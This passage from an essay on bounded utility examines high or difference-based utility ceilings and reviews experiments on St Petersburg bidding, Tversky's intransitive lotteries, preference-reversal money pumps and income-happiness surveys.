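The remark rules out choosing a ceiling for convenience, but it doesn't show that anyone's utility is unbounded. People can be wrong about what they want, and they can learn more about it without changing it. Under expected utility theory, a person's preferences between gambles determine whether their utility has a ceiling. Someone who shares Aumann's refusal to stake a long and happy life on a one-in-a-million chance already has a ceiling, while someone who would accept every improvement to the rescue has preferences that conflict with a low one. Many people have both reactions, so they have to revise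 one of them or stop maximising expected utility.

### Putting the ceiling very high

A defender can try to satisfy both reactions by raising the bound. Suppose the value of n lives is n/(n + 10¹⁵). The ten-billionth person saved then counts 99.998% as much as the first, and the agent prefers P₁₀₀₀ to P. The agent accepts the first 29 improvements to the rescue and rejects the thirtieth, when the machine could already save 10³² people. It still refuses to give up one life for a 1-in-10²⁰ chance of saving any number of people, because that chance is worth at most a hundred-thousandth of a life.

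The difficult cases return at larger numbers, for example in a rescue that starts with 10¹⁷ lives instead of 1,000. That may be tolerable, since no one has clear intuitions about such numbers. More seriously, the ceiling has to be far above the amount of good in the whole universe, and nobody knows that amount. Beckstead and Thomas report Bostrom's observation that many astrophysicists now believe the universe is infinite. If it contains infinitely many good lives, a bounded total may already be at its ceiling, and saving someone would add nothing. Unbounded totals have a similar problem, because an infinite total doesn't grow when we add one more life.

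### Counting only the difference one makes

The agent could instead apply the ceiling to the difference its own act makes. The calculation then leaves out good lives in other galaxies and the utopia's past. It still includes the coin toss and the rescue, because the agent's own choice produces those outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas mention this proposal and cite objections to it by Hilary Greaves and colleagues.

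It also brings back the problem of the moving reference point. Suppose a gain of d lives is worth d/(d + 10) and a loss of d lives is equally bad. The number of people saved depends on the roll of a die, and the agent can make three swaps, one after another. The agent measures each swap against what would happen without that swap.

| Swaps made | Saved on 1 or 2 | Saved on 3 or 4 | Saved on 5 or 6 |
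|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | 19 | 29 | 9 |
| 2 | 28 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 7 | 17 | 27 |

Each swap saves 9 more people on two of the three results and 21 fewer on the other. The agent values each gain at 0.47 and the loss at −0.68, so it accepts every time. After three swaps, three fewer people survive whatever the die shows. An agent that applied a single bounded function to the total number saved would not make all three swaps, because its preferences would be transitive.

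### A bound for one life and a bound for many

Most of these cases concern the number of people helped, and they have much less force against a limit on the value of one person's life. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that dependence on unaffected events may be less troubling there, though they leave the question open. It is natural for the value of another meal or another decade to depend on what the same person has already had. But some cases are harder. If someone with amnesia doesn't know whether they have lived for 30 happy years or 3,000, it seems odd that they would need to find out before deciding which risks to take tomorrow.

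Wilkinson also limits the defence of recklessness to moral value. Monton argued that a person lives only once, and too briefly for rare prizes to average out. Wilkinson agrees that this seems a good reason to refuse long shots when only one's own life is at stake. Moral choices are different, because countless people make them, and if enough people take long shots, some will succeed.

The claim that needs are finite is therefore most plausible when applied to each person separately. Even if the value of each life is bounded, the total across people has no upper bound, so an agent that adds up these values is timid about gambles over how good its own life is but reckless about gambles over how many people it helps.

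Kosonen proves that an agent who maximises a bounded function of total well-being will sometimes choose a prospect that is worse for some people and better for no one, even if each person's well-being is itself limited. Suppose that no one's well-being can exceed 1, and that the agent must choose between giving 1,000 people 0.49 each for certain and tossing one fair coin that gives them all 1 or all 0. If expected well-being measures how good a prospect is for a person, the coin is better for every one of them. But if the agent values a total of W at W/(W + 10), the sure option is worth 0.98 and the coin only 0.495. A defender might say that it is reasonable to be especially cautious when everyone could lose at once, but the agent would be imposing that caution on 1,000 people who each have higher expected well-being with the coin.

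## What experiments and surveys show about human wants

Most arguments about bounded utility depend on what people think they would choose if offered a million lifetimes or an endless series of bets. Psychologists and economists have studied what people choose when the prizes are a few dollars, and how satisfied people with different incomes say they are. This evidence can't settle how anyone ought to choose, but defenders of finite needs also make a claim about what people want, and the evidence can count for or against that.

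### What people bid for the St Petersburg game

Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, sold the game to 20 students at Duke University for real money, with prizes of $1, $2, $4 and so on. A week earlier, they had given each student $5 or $10 so that the students would feel they were betting their own money. Each student named the most they would pay, and the experimenters then drew a price at random. Students who had bid more than that price paid it and played, so nobody could gain by bidding less than the game was worth to them. The median bid was $1.75. Another 220 people answered a hypothetical version, and their median bid was $1.50, although one of them offered $50,000.

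These bids are far below the $25 that Hacking thought few people would pay. They are also lower than diminishing utility predicts. If utility is the logarithm of total wealth, someone with $1,000 should pay about $6 for this version.

Hayden and Platt also asked for bids on shorter games. One stopped after three tosses, paid at most $8 and had an expected prize of $2.50. Another stopped after 15 tosses, paid at most $32,768 and had an expected prize of $8.50. The median bid for every version was $1.50 or $2. Few people doubt that a university can pay $8, and nearly everyone has a use for $8. We therefore don't need a ceiling on utility, or doubt that the bank can pay, to explain a bid of $1.50 for the full game.

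Hayden and Platt propose that people look at the median prize instead of the average. Half of games pay $1 and half pay $2 or more, so the median lies between $1 and $2. People's stated reasons fit this idea fairly well. Of 254 comments, 41% mentioned the chance of a particular result, such as breaking even. Only 3% mentioned diminishing utility, and another 3% doubted the offer or the money behind it. An earlier experiment supports a similar rule. In *Experts, Novices, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave (1989) found that experts and novices both bid as if the first head would come on the second toss, which is when it comes on average.

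Another of Hayden and Platt's arguments is weaker. People offered more per game when they could play 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and Hayden and Platt say that diminishing utility predicts lower offers, which is wrong at least for logarithmic utility. A player with logarithmic utility and no other money would value one game at $2 and two games at about $2.41 each, because a good result in one can offset a bad result in the other.

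### Nine bets with the players' own money

*On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries* (Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt, 2008) reports a 2007 experiment at the University of Magdeburg that tested whether people would accept slightly favourable versions of the game. The experimenters offered 30 people nine bets with prizes of €2, €4, €8 and so on. The first bet allowed one toss, the second two, and so on up to nine. A player who never tossed a head won nothing. Each bet cost 25 cents less than its expected prize, and the experimenters picked one of the nine at random to play for real. The last column of the table gives the chance of winning more than the price.

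| Maximum tosses | Price | Largest prize | Share who accepted | Chance of a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.75 | €2 | 87% | 50% |
| 2 | €1.75 | €4 | 87% | 75% |
| 3 | €2.75 | €8 | 80% | 38% |
| 4 | €3.75 | €16 | 63% | 44% |
| 5 | €4.75 | €32 | 53% | 22% |
| 6 | €5.75 | €64 | 43% | 23% |
| 7 | €6.75 | €128 | 27% | 24% |
| 8 | €7.75 | €256 | 20% | 25% |
| 9 | €8.75 | €512 | 17% | 12% |

Someone who maximised expected money would have accepted every bet, but 26 of the 30 players refused at least one. Cox and colleagues conclude that people are averse to risk. Diminishing utility of wealth explains little of this, since a player with logarithmic utility and €2,500 would also have accepted all nine bets. The chance of a profit doesn't fully explain it either, since that chance was slightly higher in the eighth bet than in the fifth, yet acceptance fell from 53% to 20%. The players may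 have cared more about the likely loss, which grew with the price.

### Where the bids stop rising

If people's utility has a ceiling, their bids for the St Petersburg game should stop rising once the largest prize passes it. Bids should also stop rising if people ignore unlikely results and the largest prize becomes too improbable. Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, varied the largest prize to look for the point where bids level off. In one of the studies, researchers interviewed 361 people, most of them students, in a university restaurant in Hannover. Each person considered one version of the game, with prizes starting at €1.

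| Largest prize | Median offer | Average offer |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | €1 | €1.39 |
| €16 | €2 | €2.58 |
| €32 | €3 | €3.56 |
| €50 | €3 | €3.17 |
| €100 | €3 | €4.82 |
| €1,000 | €3 | €5.91 |

The median stops rising at €32, but the averages keep rising because of a few very high offers, which were probably not serious. After each interview the researchers offered to sell the game for €5. Of the 99 people who had said they would pay at least that much, only 19 bought it, and those who had named €50 or €100 refused.

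Auctions with real money gave similar results. In Granada, more than 230 students bid for games with top prizes between €16 and €1,024. The median bid was €1.10 when the top prize was €16, €1.58 when it was €32, and between €1.50 and €2 when it was higher. In Hannover, the median bid was between €1.50 and about €2 whether the top prize was €250, €1,000, €10,000 or unlimited.

Neugebauer concludes that people ignore probabilities below 1 in 32, as Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested. The other explanations would need a cutoff at the same point. If utility stopped rising at €32, a student would be just as pleased with €32 as with a fortune. If doubt about payment explained the result, students must have thought their lecturer couldn't pay more than €32.

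This is a good argument against a ceiling as the cause of low bids, but a less convincing one for a cut-off. A test that finds no difference between two groups doesn't show that there is none. Neugebauer estimates that the studies together had a 98.6% chance of detecting even a small effect, but gets that figure by multiplying the error rates of several comparisons as if they were independent, although many of them share a group of bidders. A general cut-off of 1 in 32 would also make it hard to explain why anyone buys lottery tickets or fire insurance.

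### Games with minutes instead of money

A version of the game played for waiting time is hard to reconcile with most of these explanations. As Neugebauer notes, Eike Kroll and Bodo Vogt replaced the prizes with minutes of waiting. Fifty students faced a wait of either 10 or 45 minutes in a cabin with no phone or books. A student who accepted a game with up to n tosses had n minutes taken off the wait. The experimenters then added 2 minutes if the first head came on toss 1, 4 if it came on toss 2, 8 if it came on toss 3, and so on. The expected change in the wait was zero.

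With nine tosses, a player saves seven minutes half of the time and at least one minute in seven cases out of eight, but has a 1-in-512 chance of waiting more than eight extra hours. Refusals became more common as the number of tosses rose, just as they had with money. Students who ignored every chance below 1 in 32 would expect to save four minutes, and those who looked only at the median result would expect to save five to seven. Both should accept the game, and should like it more the more tosses it allows. A dislike of all gambles on time doesn't explain the refusals either, since 27 people in a separate group of 36 preferred riskier waits to safer ones with a similar average.

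Hayden and Platt cite Kroll and Vogt's result as evidence against diminishing utility, but it is also evidence against Hayden and Platt's own median rule. People seem to become more cautious as the possible outcomes spread further apart, whether the rare outcome is a large prize or a long wait. No single theory of the St Petersburg game fits all these experiments.

The low bids also leave open whether utility has a ceiling, because agents with bounded and unbounded utility can make almost the same bids.

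### Tversky's five lotteries

Experiments on transitivity don't need large prizes. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published a study in which people chose between pairs of these lotteries:

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

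Tversky expected some people to ignore a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning and choose the larger prize. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But the chances of winning in a and e differ too much to ignore, so they would choose e over a, making their preferences circular.

*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes Tversky's procedure. In a first session, 18 students chose between neighbouring lotteries and between a and e, three times for each pair. Tversky invited back the eight who usually chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring lotteries but the better chance of winning when comparing a and e. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between every pair 20 times, and in each session they played one of their chosen lotteries for real.

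People don't always make the same choice twice, so Tversky used a version of transitivity based on how often people choose each option. Under this condition, called weak stochastic transitivity, someone who chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time should choose A over C at least half the time. By his calculation, five of the eight students violated it.

Even if all five had circular preferences, this would give little support to the view that finite needs make such preferences reasonable, since none of the students turned down a larger prize because they had enough money. They ignored a small difference and noticed a large one. Voorhoeve and Binmore explain in the same way why people accept every step in a chain of slightly milder pains.

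### Circular preferences or changing ones

A person can fail Tversky's test without having circular preferences. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an adviser who meets a student three times a week. Each time, the student offers her two of three places: the alumni centre, the library and the coffee shop. She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

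The adviser picks whichever place is nearer to where she has been teaching, and she teaches in a different building each day, so her choices only look circular.

| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Centre | Library |

The adviser's preferences are transitive on each day. Someone with finite needs may be in the same position if they are hungry one day, tired the next and lonely on the third. The adviser might even pay a little each day to meet at the nearest place, but she would get something for her money each time, like someone who buys breakfast every morning.

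Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose a different test, which allows preferences to change as long as they are transitive at each moment. Suppose someone chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Both preferences must then hold together at least 80% of the time. If their preferences are transitive at each moment, they also prefer A to C whenever both hold, so someone who chooses A over C only 70% of the time fails the test. In general, for any three options, P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) must not exceed 1. The adviser passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

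Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found no more failures than chance would produce. They also criticise researchers who measure intransitivity by counting circles, because reversing a single pair in a ranking of a hundred or so options can create one circle or a hundred, depending on how far apart the two options are in the ranking.

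Passing the test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive. A person could always prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but pick the wrong option a third of the time. Their choices would have the same percentages as the adviser's, so we can't tell the two people apart from percentages alone. A third is a high rate of error, though, and Regenwetter and colleagues object to theories that need very high rates.

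### What later analyses found

Statisticians have since reanalysed the choices of Tversky's eight students several times. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistical test. In 2014 Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober compared transitive models with one that allows any pattern of choices. The table gives the results as Ranyard and colleagues report them.

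| Analysis | Students who fail weak stochastic transitivity | Students who fail the test for changing preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky | 5 of 8 | |
| Iverson and Falmagne | 1 of 8 | |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | | At most 2 of 8 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Ranyard and colleagues | 3 of 8 | |

Attempts to repeat the experiment have also had mixed results. According to *Risky decision making* (2016), several recent studies failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications and find many individuals whose choices violate weak stochastic transitivity in the way their model predicts. The model assumes that people weigh the difference in the chance of winning against the difference in the prize, much as Fred weighs taste against price when he chooses lunch.

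Ranyard and colleagues' 2024 paper covers four replications with enough repeated choices to analyse each person separately. Earlier analyses had found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for more than a fifth of the participants, and for about a quarter, against the idea that their preferences are transitive but change. "Strong" here means that the choices are a little over three times as likely under the model that allows any pattern, which is not a demanding standard. In the paper's own analysis, for about 20% of all participants, the model of weighed differences fits better than one in which people ignore small differences altogether.

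This evidence suggests that most people's choices between such lotteries are compatible with transitivity, but that a minority probably have circular preferences. The minority is likely to be smaller for ordinary choices, because these lotteries were designed to elicit circular choices.

### Pumping real people

Tversky didn't try to exploit the students. A student who had the full circle of preferences and was willing to pay a cent for each swap would have lost five cents each time around the circle.

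Economists have run real money pumps on people with a related inconsistency, called preference reversal. Many people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet ask a higher price for the unlikely one. An experimenter can sell such a person the unlikely gamble at the higher price, swap it for the likely one, and buy that back at the lower price. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu did this in 1990, and most of the people they exploited changed their choices or prices after a few rounds.

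This suggests that people don't knowingly keep paying for what they already had, at least when they want the money. It doesn't show that their original preferences were irrational. People may have changed those preferences because they found a mistake, or just because the experimenter kept taking their money. We also can't infer from this how people with more money than they need would behave.

### Whether happiness stops rising with income

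Buffon claimed that money cannot add to happiness past a certain point. Researchers test a modern version of this claim by asking people with different incomes how they feel. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 answers to a daily survey of Americans. People with higher incomes rated their lives as a whole more highly, but above about $75,000 a year, they did not report having felt any better the day before.

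In 2018, the psychologist Andrew Jebb and colleagues looked for such plateaus in answers from more than 1.7 million people in 164 countries. They estimated that people's ratings of their lives as a whole level off at an income of about $95,000 a year, and their everyday feelings at $60,000 to $75,000. The plateau came at higher incomes in richer regions. A need fixed by human nature should cost roughly the same to meet everywhere, after adjusting for prices. The regional differences fit better with a reference point that depends on how other people live, as Buffon thought necessary income did.

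In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found no plateau in happiness as income rose. He used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed Americans at random moments how they felt, and they answered on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Across about 1.7 million answers, average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, just as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together to learn why their results differed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a neutral third member. In 2023 they reported that both patterns appeared in Killingsworth's data. Among the unhappiest 15% to 20% of people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. Among everyone else it continued to rise, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000. The 2010 survey had missed the continued rise because it asked only yes-or-no questions about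 feelings. Most people with good incomes already gave the best possible answers, so the survey could detect reductions in misery but not increases in happiness.

Median happiness differs by only about five points out of 100 between people with household incomes of $15,000 and people with household incomes of $250,000. People with different incomes also differ in many other ways that affect happiness, such as their health and the kind of work they do, so none of these surveys can show how much happier a given person would be with more money.

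Data on the very rich are more limited but point the same way. In a 2018 study of more than 4,000 millionaires by Grant Donnelly and colleagues, those with more than about $8 million or $10 million were modestly happier than those with less. In 2024 Killingsworth found that wealthy people were considerably more satisfied with their lives than people earning over $500,000 a year. His comparison combines different surveys, and rich people who agree to answer questions about their fortunes may not be typical.

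### Why satisfaction is not utility

A steady rise with the logarithm of income doesn't show that even happiness is unbounded. Suppose the first doubling of income adds 1 point of happiness and each later doubling adds 1% less than the one before. The total gain can never exceed 100 points. Yet five doublings, from $15,000 to $480,000, would add 4.90 points, and no survey of this kind could distinguish that from the 5 points they would add if every gain were equal.

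A plateau in survey answers wouldn't show that utility is bounded either. Every survey scale has a highest answer, and someone who has already given it cannot report an improvement. People may also judge their lives against what they are used to. A person who answers 8 out of 10 before and after a pay rise may still prefer the higher salary.

People also want things other than their own happiness. In 2012 the economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues described pairs of options to survey respondents, such as a job with better pay and a job with more time for sleep. They asked respondents which option would make them happier and which they would choose. The two answers usually matched, but not always. People's choices also depended on their sense of purpose, their control over their lives, their families' happiness and their social status.

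Someone whose mood stopped improving at $100,000 a year may still have good reasons to want a million, for their children or charity. To look for a ceiling on that person's utility, researchers would have to ask about gambles instead of moods.
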